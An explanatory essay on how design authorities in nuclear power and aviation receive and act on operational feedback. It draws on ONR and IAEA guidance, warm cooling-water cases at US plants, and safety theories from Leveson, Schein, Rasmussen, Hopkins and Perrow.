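# Design authority and operational feedback in safety-critical organisations

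## What a design authority is and how it hears from operations

A design authority is the body that has the responsibility and knowledge to maintain a design's integrity, and that approves or rejects changes to it. The term is common in nuclear power and defence engineering. Other industries have close equivalents, such as the aircraft manufacturer that is responsible to the aviation regulator for an airliner's design. The design authority usually does not run the system. Pilots fly the aircraft and shift crews run the reactor, and what they learn reaches the design authority only if somebody passes it on. AI developers may have a similar division, with one team training a model and another monitoring it in use.

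*Design Authority Capability* (2025), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), places the design authority inside the licensee, the company that holds the site licence. The design authority is the function responsible for the integrity of the design and for the overall basis of the plant's safety, from construction to decommissioning, and it must have the knowledge to maintain both. It should have "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is", know the research behind the design, and be able to reproduce the original calculations.

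Operations are the people who run, maintain or watch the system in use, such as control-room staff, maintenance crews, flight crews and monitoring teams. The design basis is the set of conditions and events that the design has to withstand, for example the highest flood or the warmest river water, along with the reasons for including them. A design assumption is a belief about the equipment, its surroundings or its users that the design's safety depends on. Some assumptions appear in the design basis as numbers, but others, like the assumption that a crew will recognise a certain alarm, may never have been written down.

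A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an existing plant, ONR would ordinarily give ownership of the safety case to operations, who are directly responsible for safety, rather than to the design authority. The owners of the safety case therefore need the design authority's approval to change the design it describes. Operational feedback is information from use that reaches those who can change the design. For example, a temperature recorded in a control-room log becomes feedback only when it reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

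### Why the two roles came apart

A nuclear plant runs for 40 years or more. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) points out that this is probably longer than the careers of the plant's staff and the vendor's staff. Unless someone is responsible for preserving the reasons behind the design, they are lost when the people who know them leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) devoted a 2003 report to this problem, *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life*, which divides the work among designers, operators and regulators. A later IAEA safety report warned that core knowledge erodes as staff age and leave. The IAEA also has guidance on "design basis reconstitution" for plants that need to re-establish the basis of their own design.

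One design also serves many sites, and a crew at one site can't see what happens at the others. In 2012 a nuclear industry task force looked at boiling-water reactors with the Mark I containment, the type involved in the Fukushima accident. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*, it found that operators had each improved the emergency venting system to suit their own preferences, so plants that began with a common design had come to differ. A body that oversees several sites can at least notice these differences, and can see that a surprise at one plant is relevant to others of the same design.

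The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* assigns prime responsibility for safety, and therefore for design changes, to the operator as the licensee. Yet operators often lack the knowledge to judge a design change. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International singles out new operators, small operators, and those that buy a turnkey plant, one delivered ready to run. The 2012 task force thought it could be impractical to expect every utility to be its own design authority.

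The usual remedy is a responsible designer, an outside organisation (often the original maker) contracted to keep the detailed knowledge. The design authority must still understand enough to judge the responsible designer's work, and ONR expects the licensee to plan for that company being taken over or going bankrupt.

### The feedback loop

A design assumption stays current only if reports from operations reach the design authority and it responds with a change or a considered decision to change nothing. This process has five steps.

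1. Observe. Operations notice that the equipment, its surroundings or its users differ from what the design assumes.
2. Report. Operations send the observation to the design authority, with enough detail to be of use.
3. Interpret. The design authority, often with the responsible designer, works out which assumption the observation touches and what follows for safety.
4. Decide. The design authority approves a change, rejects one, or concludes that the design can stand. In nuclear power the regulator must also agree to many such changes.
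5. Return. The change goes back to operations as new equipment, a new limit, a new procedure or new training, and operations put it into effect.

Outsiders tend to overlook the third step, which is to review whether the design assumptions are still adequate in light of operating experience and new research. The World Nuclear Association lists this review among the duties of a design authority. To do it, reviewers need to know what the assumptions are and why they were made.

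### An invented example: cooling water at 27 °C

A hypothetical plant draws its cooling water from a river, and its engineers designed it for water no warmer than 25 °C. One summer, the site records 27 °C on nine days.

The crew notices this because there is a thermometer at the intake and somebody compares its reading with 25. The shift manager reports it, giving the dates, hours, readings and the reactor's power at the time.

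An engineer at the design authority looks up where the 25 °C figure came from. The designers sized the heat exchangers so that, after an accident, river water at 25 °C could carry away the reactor's remaining heat. In that accident, the water on the hot side enters the exchangers at 45 °C. With the flows unchanged, the heat an exchanger removes is proportional to the difference between the two streams' inlet temperatures. That difference is 20 degrees when the river is at 25 °C and 18 degrees when it is at 27 °C, so the exchangers remove 10 per cent less heat at the higher river temperature.

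Whether this matters depends on how much spare capacity the designers left. Suppose that at 25 °C the exchangers could remove 15 per cent more heat than the accident requires. At 27 °C they could then remove 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 times the required amount, so the plant was safe on all nine days, with a margin of 3.5 per cent. At 28 °C they could remove only 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 times the required amount. Operators cannot see either of these figures from the control room.

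The design authority decides on two changes. The plant will now shut down if the river temperature exceeds 27 °C, and at the next long outage fitters will install larger exchangers, sized for 30 °C. Operations receives the new shutdown rule as an instruction, an alarm setting and an hour of training. Operations also revises the safety case, and the crew continues to check the thermometer, now against a different limit.

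Now let each step fail in turn.

Suppose nobody observes the nine hot days. The thermometer works, but the site keeps only the monthly mean, 24 °C, which doesn't show them.

Alternatively, the crew notices the 27 °C, starts a spare pump and writes a line in the shift log, which nobody at head office reads. The plant runs well all summer, so the crew concludes that 27 °C is fine and has no reason to treat 28 °C differently.

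The report may also reach people who cannot interpret it. The engineer who chose 25 °C retired long ago, and the files record the number but not the reason for it. Her successor assumes the limit concerns the turbine's efficiency, replies that the plant lost a little output, and closes the report.

Engineers may interpret the feedback well and still not get a decision. They calculate the 3.5 per cent, but the exchangers are expensive, so a committee postpones them. Meanwhile the site receives a waiver (formal permission to operate without meeting a design requirement) for this summer and then for the next, although by this point everyone concerned knows the assumption is false.

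The decision may also fail to reach the plant. For example, the design authority may approve the 27 °C rule and amend the design basis while the control room keeps using the old instructions. An auditor who reads only the design authority's documents would miss the problem, because those documents are up to date.

From the river bank, these five plants look the same: warm water, electricity and no accident. The trouble shows only when a second event occurs, such as a burst pipe on a 28 °C day, and an investigator would then have to trace the same warm water back to five quite different faults.

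### Warm water at real plants

Indian Point 2, on the Hudson River in New York State, had a design limit of 85 °F (29 °C) for its cooling water, and in the summer of 1988 the river occasionally exceeded it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed 90 °F until 1 October 1988. In July 1989 the owner, Consolidated Edison, applied for a permanent limit of 95 °F, supported by a new safety evaluation from the manufacturer, Westinghouse. Twelve days later the river passed 85 °F again, and the plant needed another temporary waiver. The permanent change came no earlier than March 1990. Operating experience did lead to a new design limit, but over two summers the plant relied on temporary permissions when the water was warm.

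The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for Indian Point 2 also shows how much work the interpretation takes. Westinghouse and the owner had to assess how the extra ten degrees would affect the pumps, seals, diesel generators, air compressors and spent fuel pool. With the river at 95 °F, the plant would need up to 29 hours to reach cold shutdown, and the limit was 30. The fan coolers might no longer keep the containment building below its 120 °F limit, so that limit also had to rise, to 130 °F. The change gave control room operators new tasks, since for eight kinds of equipment they might have to adjust cooling flows by hand or isolate other users of the cooling water.

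The neighbouring unit, Indian Point 3, had a different owner, the Power Authority of the State of New York. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for that unit records that the Power Authority applied for the same change, from 85 to 95 °F, eleven days after Consolidated Edison did. Both organisations used the same river and had relied on the same outdated assumption.

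CT Mirror, a local news outlet, reported in 2012 that plant scientists at Millstone 2 in Connecticut had watched Long Island Sound warm by about 0.7 °F a decade since the unit opened in 1975. The temperature limit for the water the unit used was 75 °F (24 °C). In July 2012, with the water close to that limit, the owner, Dominion, asked the NRC for permission to use the average of several thermometers instead of the highest reading. The NRC agreed on 10 August. Two days later even the average reached 75 °F, and Dominion shut the unit down for twelve days. According to CT Mirror, Dominion only then began the engineering analysis of whether the plant could safely use warmer water.

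The plant's water temperature limit rose to 80 °F, according to the Associated Press' *Connecticut’s nuclear plant can use warmer water*. CT Mirror adds that Dominion relied on the existing equipment and installed more accurate thermometers.

The limit worked as intended, although electricity generation was lost, so it would be unfair to call this a safety failure. NRC's *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012) also accepts that Dominion could not reasonably have applied for the emergency change earlier, because an exceptional hot spell had caused the emergency. Both accounts can be true, because a slow trend shows that the analysis will be needed but not in which August the limit will be exceeded. Nothing in these accounts explains why the analysis was not done sooner.

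Millstone's good news was partly due to luck, or at least to somebody's prudence long before. *Nuclear power and high sea water temperatures*, from the Swedish nuclear-information group Analysgruppen, describes the size of the heat exchangers as an economic compromise, because large ones cost more and take up room, while small ones may not cope when the sea is warm. A plant's margin therefore depends on a compromise its designers made decades ago. *Fission Stories #179*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that the temperature limit at Turkey Point in Florida could rise from 100 to 104 °F because the exchangers had spare capacity. The group is a persistent critic of the industry, so its agreement carries more weight here. Another plant at the same water temperature might have had no spare capacity.

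British evidence is broader and more recent. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s Themed Inspection on Climate Change* (2025) collected answers from fourteen organisations about 32 sites and included visits to five. Many sites measured heat and other hazards day to day, but not all of the industry reviewed the data for long-term trends or used them in safety cases. ONR judged that four of the five sites it visited only partly met its expectations, though it found no fundamental shortfall in their present protection. The weak point in the feedback loop was therefore between measurement and the safety case, but the inspectors did not examine whether the separation of design from operations caused it.

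Changes can also be slow to get back to operations. EDF Energy Nuclear Generation, which runs Heysham 1 in Lancashire, turned an assumption about air temperature into a rule to shut the reactors down above 36 °C. ONR (2024) was satisfied with the rule and the checks on it, but observed that the company was not carrying out its engineering change commitments in good time across its fleet.

### Three forms of the split

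The organisational separation between design authority and operations varies widely. In British civil nuclear power they are normally two departments of one company, under the same board, but the regulator's principles keep them separate to avoid a conflict of interest.

In other cases, the operator and the design authority are separate companies. An airline flies aircraft whose designs belong to their manufacturers, and the vendor of a new reactor may own its design. Operational reports then have to pass between companies that are bound by a contract and perhaps in a commercial dispute. The advantage is that the manufacturer can hear from every operator of the same design, which no single operator can.

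A state body may also hold the authority. ONR notes that the design authority for British submarine reactors is separate from the licensee. It is a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence, and it serves several licensees, whose role is to cooperate with it intelligently. A licensee that disagrees with this body cannot switch to another design authority.

Real arrangements mix these forms. Consolidated Edison was responsible for its plant, Westinghouse did the analysis, and a federal regulator had to approve the result.

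Separating the design authority from operations can either keep design assumptions current or let them go stale. A body with no production targets can insist on a 25-degree limit for cooling water and remember the reason for it. But it is not at the intake in August, so it knows only what somebody chooses to report about the river. Cooling water temperature is also about the easiest assumption to check because a thermometer measures it directly, whereas no instrument can check the assumption that a tired crew will understand a warning light.

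## What theory predicts when designers and operators are separated

The relevant theorists mostly wrote about accidents or organisations in general, and none set out to explain design authorities. Each theory still implies something about what happens when the people who understand a design work far from the people who use it. The theorists disagree about whether the problem is what designers know, how they interpret it, or who decides.

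### The designer's picture of the plant

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Nancy Leveson, 2015) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller here is anyone or anything that acts to keep a process within safe limits, such as a piece of software, a shift manager or a regulator. Every controller relies on a model of the process, a set of beliefs about how it works and its current state. If those beliefs are false, the controller can unknowingly give a dangerous instruction. Leveson finds that the usual reason for false beliefs is missing or inadequate feedback. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion occurred in 2005, operators believed that the liquid in one unit was below its limit, and the tank had no sensor above the maximum fill level to show otherwise.

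A design authority is also a controller in this sense. It controls a whole plant or fleet by issuing limits, drawings and procedures, and it gets nearly all its feedback through other people.

Leveson's earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), explains how the designer's model can go wrong without anyone making a mistake. The designer forms it before the plant exists and has to work with averages. A valve in the model closes in the average time, while real valves are a little faster or slower. Builders depart from the drawings, and the plant changes as it ages. Operators start from the designer's model, because their training comes from it, and then correct it by experience. Procedures always lag behind these corrections. The operators' model is often the better one, but they learn the limits of safe behaviour partly by crossing them. When operators depart from the procedure, people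 say they are doing their job if they turn out to be right, but investigators tend to blame them if they are wrong.

Leveson's theory predicts that design assumptions become outdated wherever operational feedback is missing or late. It predicts no harm from distance itself, so a remote design authority with good feedback should perform well.

Leveson recommends writing down each safety assumption when the designers make it and attaching a warning sign, which she calls a leading indicator. Each entry specifies how and when somebody will check the assumption, and what they will do if it has failed. She wants the action decided in advance because people who have just received bad news tend to find reasons to wait.

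She had tried this on TCAS, the device in airliners that detects a possible collision and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that airliners fly at up to 600 knots, so two of them could approach each other at 1,200 knots. They also assumed that traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and would not exceed that density for the next 20 years. An assumption like that holds only for a limited time, so somebody has to count aircraft to check it. Other assumptions concern people. Pilots can switch off the instructions to climb or descend, and the designers assumed that they would do so only during take-off or on the final approach to parallel runways. An auditor can check whether crews keep to this, though no gauge measures it.

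A complete list of assumptions would be very long. Engineers usually shorten such lists by dropping assumptions that seem unlikely to fail, but Leveson would keep every one that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She distrusts estimates of likelihood, citing the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. They were assumed to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in the first 52,000.

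There is little evidence that the method works. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used a version of it at a drinking-water plant to identify 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and the plant adopted 14. The staff therefore found the list useful, but this does not show that it prevents accidents. Leveson concedes that her own experience with TCAS is anecdotal.

### Reports that arrive and change nothing

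Even when operational feedback arrives, *Three Cultures of Management* (Edgar Schein, 1996) gives reasons to doubt that the people who receive it will understand it. Schein is explaining why companies fail to learn, and safety is only one of his examples. He argues that operators, engineers and executives belong to different occupational cultures, each with assumptions that its members no longer notice. Operators learn that the world is partly unpredictable, that they depend on one another, and that rules can get in the way when something unforeseen happens. Engineers prefer solutions that work without people, so they would rather add an automatic safeguard than rely on a crew. Executives manage from a distance, and they worry about money because boards and investors do.

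Schein doesn't think any of the three cultures (operators, engineers and executives) is wrong. But engineers and executives take their standards largely from peers in other companies, so when one of them learns to think like an operator, their successor will probably undo the progress.

Schein draws on research at nuclear plants by John Carroll and Constance Perin. Operators there understood how the plant's systems depended on one another, while managers one or two levels up saw separate technical and financial issues. The plants' own improvement plans often needed money for training and redesign, and sometimes needed exceptions to formal rules. Engineers looked for a standard solution, executives looked at the cost, and often nothing happened. In organisations like these, Schein writes, operators may "covertly do things their own way", while the engineers and executives conclude that operators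 need tighter control.

In one of his cases, a development team at a car company began to disclose design problems as soon as it found them, instead of waiting until it had a solution, as was the custom. Senior managers saw the problems accumulate and decided that the team was out of control. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at considerably lower cost, but the company disbanded it. A design authority that compares sites by the number of problems they report could make the same mistake, because the most candid site will look like the worst.

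The psychologist James Reason had described a similar filter a few years earlier, in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). He observes that managers get quick, clear feedback about production, while feedback about safety is intermittent and often misleading until something terrible happens. When bad news does reach them, they may blame it on careless operators and point to all the safety devices they have already installed.

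Reason also uses Ron Westrum's classification of how organisations respond to safety information. Some deny the problem. Others repair it locally, by disciplining an operator or modifying one machine, and deny that it has wider implications. The best organisations act everywhere the problem could occur. Local repair is probably harder for an outsider to spot than denial, because the file shows a report, an action and a closing date even though the same false design assumption remains at every other site.

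Jens Rasmussen, a Danish systems engineer, was more concerned with changes that nobody thinks worth reporting. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described work as confined by three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from overload, so daily practice drifts towards an accident. Diane Vaughan described a similar process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a requirement because no disaster has yet followed.

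*Engineering a Safer World* uses a point of Rasmussen's to explain why drift is hard to stop. Most of the decisions that contribute to drift are sound by the standards of the people who make them, given their budgets and deadlines. But the safety of those decisions depends on what other departments have decided, which the people making them usually can't see.

Leveson's example of drift is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of toxic gas in 1984 caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant was losing money, and the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature was turned off, probably to save money. The threshold of the temperature alarm was raised to match the higher temperature, which removed any chance of an early warning.

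If Rasmussen is right, designers' beliefs about how people work will become outdated faster than their beliefs about steel or water, and soonest where money is short. A better reporting channel would help only a little, because crews report what surprises them and so won't report gradual changes in how they work. Someone from outside has to observe the work to find those changes.

### Who should decide

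High-reliability theory predicts that separating designers from operators does little harm as long as decisions can move to the people with the relevant expertise. The research began with organisations that had very few disasters despite the potential for many. Todd La Porte's group at Berkeley studied American air traffic control, a Californian utility's power generation, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Reason recounts that authority followed rank in routine work but passed to whoever had the relevant skill under heavy load. When an air traffic controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues gathered round, pointed silently at the danger spots, and left when the load eased.

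For design questions, though, the relevant expertise is split between the crew, who know what the plant is doing now, and the designers, who know why a limit is where it is. Under the principle, the crew decides when to stop and the design authority decides when to move a limit. The principle is less helpful when a crew wants to keep running slightly outside a limit it believes is wrong.

*Engineering a Safer World* disputes the idea that front-line staff will have the knowledge they need. Even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing, but this only sends the aircraft round again, which is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic nearby. At busy city airports, aircraft going round have come too close to others taking off on a crossing runway. Pilots must be free to go round, but only somebody responsible for the whole airport can make that safe.

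Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the Berkeley findings apply to complex technology at all. They argue that the organisations in these studies knew their equipment almost completely, that the equipment changed slowly, and that safety was the main goal of carrier flying in peacetime. They are promoting a rival theory, but the Berkeley researchers themselves used the phrase "nearly full knowledge". Design authorities exist largely because organisations lose that kind of knowledge.

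Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argues that engineers should report to a central technical line that is independent of production targets. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo set out his argument in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (2020), drawing on BP's Texas City explosion and its 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout. BP ran its sites almost as separate businesses, with engineers who answered to the local manager. When an engineer proposed a better practice, that manager immediately weighed it against production and cost, and no senior engineer considered it on its technical merits. Head office experts issued guidelines but did not check how the sites used them.

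Many firms compromise with a matrix, in which a site's safety manager reports to both the site's boss and head office. Monteiro and colleagues expect one of these reporting lines to become a formality. Usually one boss chooses the safety manager, sets the goals and judges the results, and that boss will tend to prevail. An organisation chart is therefore weak evidence of independence, and it would be more useful to know who writes the safety manager's annual appraisal.

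They predict that, at some point, one of a decentralised firm's sites is more likely to trade safety against production carelessly, but they don't claim that such a firm must have an accident. They also acknowledge that centralising overloads senior managers and slows decisions. Leveson describes how approvals can then take so long that engineers begin to work around them, and she suggests treating a rise in review times as a warning sign.

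There are other reasons for doubt. A central technical line is still part of the company, and if the whole company is short of money, the people at the top of that line will face the pressure too. Both BP cases are disasters, so they can't show how many decentralised firms have operated safely.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that neither central nor local control was adequate for some systems. His theory rests on two properties, which Dulac and colleagues summarise. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack to absorb it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that complex systems need local control, because the people on the spot have to work out what is happening and improvise.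 Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time to improvise and everyone has to carry out a prepared response. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought no organisation could meet both demands at once.

Perrow's theory predicts that moving authority between designers and operators will replace one kind of accident with another. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic because, in their view, Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also make a system simpler, or build in more slack, so that operators can safely use their own judgement. The design authority therefore partly chooses how much local control a plant can tolerate.

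### What a hundred sites can teach the centre

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, puts more weight on experience in service than on lines of authority. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that no test or calculation can show in advance that an airliner is as reliable as airliners have turned out to be. Manufacturers achieved that reliability by changing their designs gradually, while airlines flew them for many millions of hours and investigators learned from the failures. The lessons continued to apply because each new aircraft was much like the last. Reactors are fewer and more varied, so their designers have much less experience to draw on. Downer's account implies that assumptions stop holding mainly when something new is introduced, and that a separate design authority is useful partly because it can refuse changes.

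Pooling experience across sites can reveal rare faults that a single site is unlikely to see. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 50 years at each site, so that the expected number of cases at one site over five years is 5/50 = 0.1. If cases occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. The chance of at least one case at a site in five years is therefore 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent, so crews at about nine sites in ten would see none. Across 100 such sites, the expected number of cases over the same period is ten.

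If the sites report only one case in ten, chosen at random, the centre expects one report. The number of reports also follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no report is e^(−1), or 37 per cent, and the chance of exactly one is the same. That leaves a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The second report matters because engineers can easily dismiss the first as a local oddity. The centre will wait ten years on average for its second report, and in ten years the sites can expect to see the fault twenty times.

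| Sites and reporting, over five years | Reports expected | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site, all cases | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 100 sites, all cases | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100 sites, three cases in ten | 3 | 80% |
| 100 sites, one case in ten | 1 | 26% |
| 20 sites, one case in ten | 0.2 | 2% |

A centre with 100 sites that report one case in ten receives no more reports than a centre with ten sites that report everything. The bottom row shows the case where the 100 sites are split among five variants of the design and engineers treat a report about one variant as irrelevant to the others. Something similar could happen when operators each modify a common design, as they did with the venting systems of Mark I reactors.

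The Poisson assumption leaves out a good deal. The rate may rise as equipment ages. One heatwave can affect every plant on a river, and if cases cluster like that, the centre may still expect one report on average, but its chance of receiving none will be higher than 37 per cent. Reporting is also selective, because crews are more likely to report a fault that stopped the plant than one they can fix in a minute, and they cannot report a fault they do not recognise. The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the second report remembers the first. It leaves out severity too, and waiting for two reports is too dangerous if a single case could destroy a plant.

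### Eight ways for the loop to fail

Taken together, the theories suggest at least eight ways in which the feedback loop can break.

1. Nobody has the job of observing. The designers relied on an assumption that the site has never heard of, so there is no record to find afterwards. Leveson's list of assumptions is meant for this case.
2. Managers filter the reports. Reason notes that the results of audits of unsafe acts usually go no higher than the supervisors, who can correct a worker but not a design.
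3. Operators work around a fault silently. Rasmussen would expect them to do it because it is quicker, and Schein because they think that the engineers won't understand. The better they cope, the less the design authority hears.
4. The design authority explains a report away, often as operator error. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system in which a light showed that power had reached a relief valve, but not that the valve had opened. An operator trusted the light and left the backup valve shut, and there was an explosion. Blaming the operator would have left the wiring as it was.
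5. The organisation accepts a correction but does not fund it, or nobody sees it through. An audit at Bhopal two years before the disaster found that many of the safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them.
6. The change never reaches the site, as when the control room in the cooling-water example kept its old instructions.
7. Each side assumes that the other owns the problem. Leveson counts this among the risks that arise whenever two groups control the same process.
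8. The design authority gives way to production pressure. This is the failure that worries Hopkins. The records may look complete, with a report, an analysis and a decision each time, except that the decision is always to carry on.

A single accident can involve several of these. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. The designers of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance device, had already decided that pilots should obey it if it and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Leveson identifies three assumptions about how such conflicts would go: two controllers would be on duty, pilots would follow the device, and airlines would train them to. For some time, the Swiss control centre had been operating at night with fewer than two controllers on duty. Nobody had checked whether pilots would follow the device. The airline involved had not been training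 its pilots to do so for a long time, and either nobody was responsible for making sure that it did, or whoever was responsible had not done so. The designers' rule was sound, but not every crew had been trained to follow it, and nobody was in a position to tell the designers.

### Evidence that would tell the theories apart

Almost any accident file can illustrate most of these theories, because investigators work backwards from a disaster and will always find some step that failed. James Reason admitted that his own account of hidden failures would be of little value if people could identify them only in hindsight. Stronger evidence would include cases in which designers received operators' feedback and acted on it, and organisations that never separated design from operation.

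Knowing where reports stop would help distinguish Leveson's theory from Schein's. Leveson's is supported if design authorities acted sensibly on what they knew but lacked the crucial fact, and if corrections came faster once they had a better channel. Schein's is supported if the files contain many reports that engineers received and misread. In that case, having engineers and operators spend time together should help more than a new reporting system. If Rasmussen's drift is occurring, repeated audits should show a gap between procedure and practice that widens when budgets tighten. If the gap widens just as quickly where designers and operators share a building, separation is not the main cause.

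Researchers could test Hopkins's argument at a company that had its engineers report through a central line instead of to site managers and changed little else. They could compare how often managers overruled the engineers, and how long approvals took, before and after the move. If managers overruled the engineers less often but approvals slowed and workarounds multiplied, the results would partly support both Hopkins and his critics. High-reliability researchers would instead examine whether the person who understood the problem was able to act during moments of heavy load. Perrow would expect any such reform to help in simpler systems and to disappoint in complex, tightly coupled ones.

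Testing Downer's claim means comparing old and new designs under the same design authority. If he is right, novel designs should produce more surprises than mature ones even when the organisation stays the same, and the surprises should become rarer as service experience grows. If two fleets of the same design and age had very different records under different reporting arrangements, that would count against him. Such clean comparisons are rare. The two owners at Indian Point came close to providing one, but they responded to the warm river in the same way, so there is no difference to explain.

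## How nuclear and aviation rules divide the authority

Nuclear and aviation regulators have both had to decide who may change a design and who must consider feedback from operations. Nuclear rules place the design authority inside the company that runs the plant. Under aviation rules, the manufacturer is responsible for the design and a regulator imposes changes on airlines. These rules show what regulators concluded from experience, including accidents. They are much weaker evidence that the arrangements work, because regulators can set requirements without measuring the results.

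### Why nuclear operators hold the role

*Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19), a 2003 IAEA report written by outside advisers for senior managers, warns about changes that look harmless one at a time. An operator may raise a reactor's power, leave fuel in for longer, lengthen the time between refuelling stops and extend the plant's life. These changes can affect the same systems, so somebody has to consider them together. The advisers expected many such changes because managers were under constant pressure to get the greatest return from their plants.

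The knowledge needed to judge these changes is at first spread among the reactor vendor, the steam generator manufacturer, the designers of the electrical systems and many others. They hand over manuals and safety documents when the plant starts up, but most of the highly specialised knowledge stays with them.

In aviation, the manufacturer needs a type certificate for each aircraft model and the regulator's approval as a design organisation. The IAEA advisers gave four reasons why nuclear power had not developed in the same way. Regulators hold the operator responsible for both the design and its safe operation. In most countries the law makes the licensee alone liable for damage from an accident. A plant is often a unique combination of reactor, other equipment and site. The designers may also have formed a consortium to build that one plant, so there is no single manufacturer to consult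 afterwards. The operator is often the only organisation that can see the whole design and how it has changed over years of use.

One proposal for nuclear plants was to have a single design authority within the operating organisation formally approve every design change. It assigns parts of the plant to responsible designers, who can approve or reject changes to those parts, but it remains responsible for the whole plant.

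INSAG-19 was advisory, but the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, a design standard issued in 2012 and revised in 2016, made INSAG-19's central idea a requirement. The operating organisation must have a "formally designated entity" that is responsible for the safety of the plant's design. This entity must keep design knowledge up to date, take account of operating experience, and ensure that every change is reviewed, documented and approved. National regulators decide how far to apply the standard to the plants they regulate.

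ONR remarks that the IAEA's standards do not address the design authority explicitly. The standards do not use the term, but their "designated entity" is much the same body. More importantly, ONR makes independence from operations its first principle, whereas the IAEA requirement for a designated entity does not mention it.

### What British inspectors look for

ONR's guide describes good practice for inspectors and is not itself law. The legally binding requirements are the conditions attached to each site's licence, such as the duty to keep enough competent staff. ONR expects new facilities to meet the guide in full, and existing licensees to compare themselves with it and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable.

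The head of the design authority should report to the company's board, either directly or through an executive director, so that the board hears an authoritative view of the design. Several departments can share the work, each under an "authorised designer" who knows the relevant part of the plant. NASA's technical authority is also meant to be independent of the agency's programme managers.

Operations normally own the safety case, but the design authority may own a new plant's until an operations department can take it over. ONR then expects the design authority to maintain a "Design Safety Case" for the plant's whole life. The design authority uses it to record modifications, along with operating experience from every operator of the design, and analyses the record for trends. A plant may therefore have two safety cases, kept by different people, which will diverge if operations revise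 theirs without the design authority knowing.

The design authority makes the final decision on proposed design changes. It also rules on concessions, which are permissions to accept a part that departs from its specification. For example, if a supplier delivers a valve with a thinner wall than the drawing shows, the design authority decides whether the plant can use it. If a main contractor handles minor concessions itself, the design authority can overrule the contractor.

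The design authority has less power over a plant that is already running. If it believes that operations are compromising safety, it can recommend changing or suspending them, but it cannot order either. This limit is important when design assumptions become outdated. In the cooling-water example, the river warmed while the plant stayed the same, so the design authority would have no proposal to veto and would have to persuade the people who want to keep generating electricity.

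The limit on the design authority's power is sensible. Leveson counts two groups controlling one process as a risk in itself, and a design office that could shut a reactor down remotely might do so without knowing the plant's condition that day. ONR tells inspectors to check that the company has a way of settling such disagreements, and the design authority can take them to the board through its reporting line. Taking a disagreement to the board will be quick enough when a pump is wearing out, but may be too slow when the problem is one afternoon's heat, unless the design authority has already turned its concern into an operating limit that the crew must obey.

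To make good recommendations, the design authority has to know how the plant is being run. ONR wants operators to have a duty to tell the design authority about any planned change that may affect the plant's safety performance, including changes to working practice that don't alter the equipment. That duty would not cover the warm river, since the operators had not planned a change. ONR also expects somebody to compare the plant's actual performance with the safety case. This would catch the problem if the comparison included river temperature and used data more detailed than monthly means.

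For submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, the design authority is outside the licensee, and a second regulator, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, oversees it. ONR works with that regulator on safety at the licensed sites. If the licensee and the designers disagree, each regulator may see only part of the disagreement.

### Independent, but close enough to know

A design authority that shares an office and a budget with operations will probably hear about problems sooner, but it will also find it harder to reject a change its colleagues badly want. ONR tries to get both early warning and independence by separating the reporting lines and requiring information to pass between them. The design authority should have "full and immediate access to relevant information" from the whole company and from its responsible designers.

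However, an engineer with access to every shift log may never open one, or may not see what an entry means. Schein would expect this even when everyone follows the rules, because engineers and operators have learned to notice different things. A formal right to information helps most when someone already knows what to ask about.

The tension is sharpest in ONR's rule against bypassing the design authority. Inspectors should check that responsible designers and the plant's operators or maintenance staff cannot get around it by dealing directly with each other. For example, a maintenance manager with a worn pump might ring the manufacturer, who recommends a newer seal. The seal may be excellent, but the manufacturer may not know that the plant raised its power last year, or that the pump now runs hotter. If the two of them settle the matter by telephone, the design authority's records will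 no longer match the pump. ONR also wants the contracts to keep responsible designers free of conflicts of interest with the operations department.

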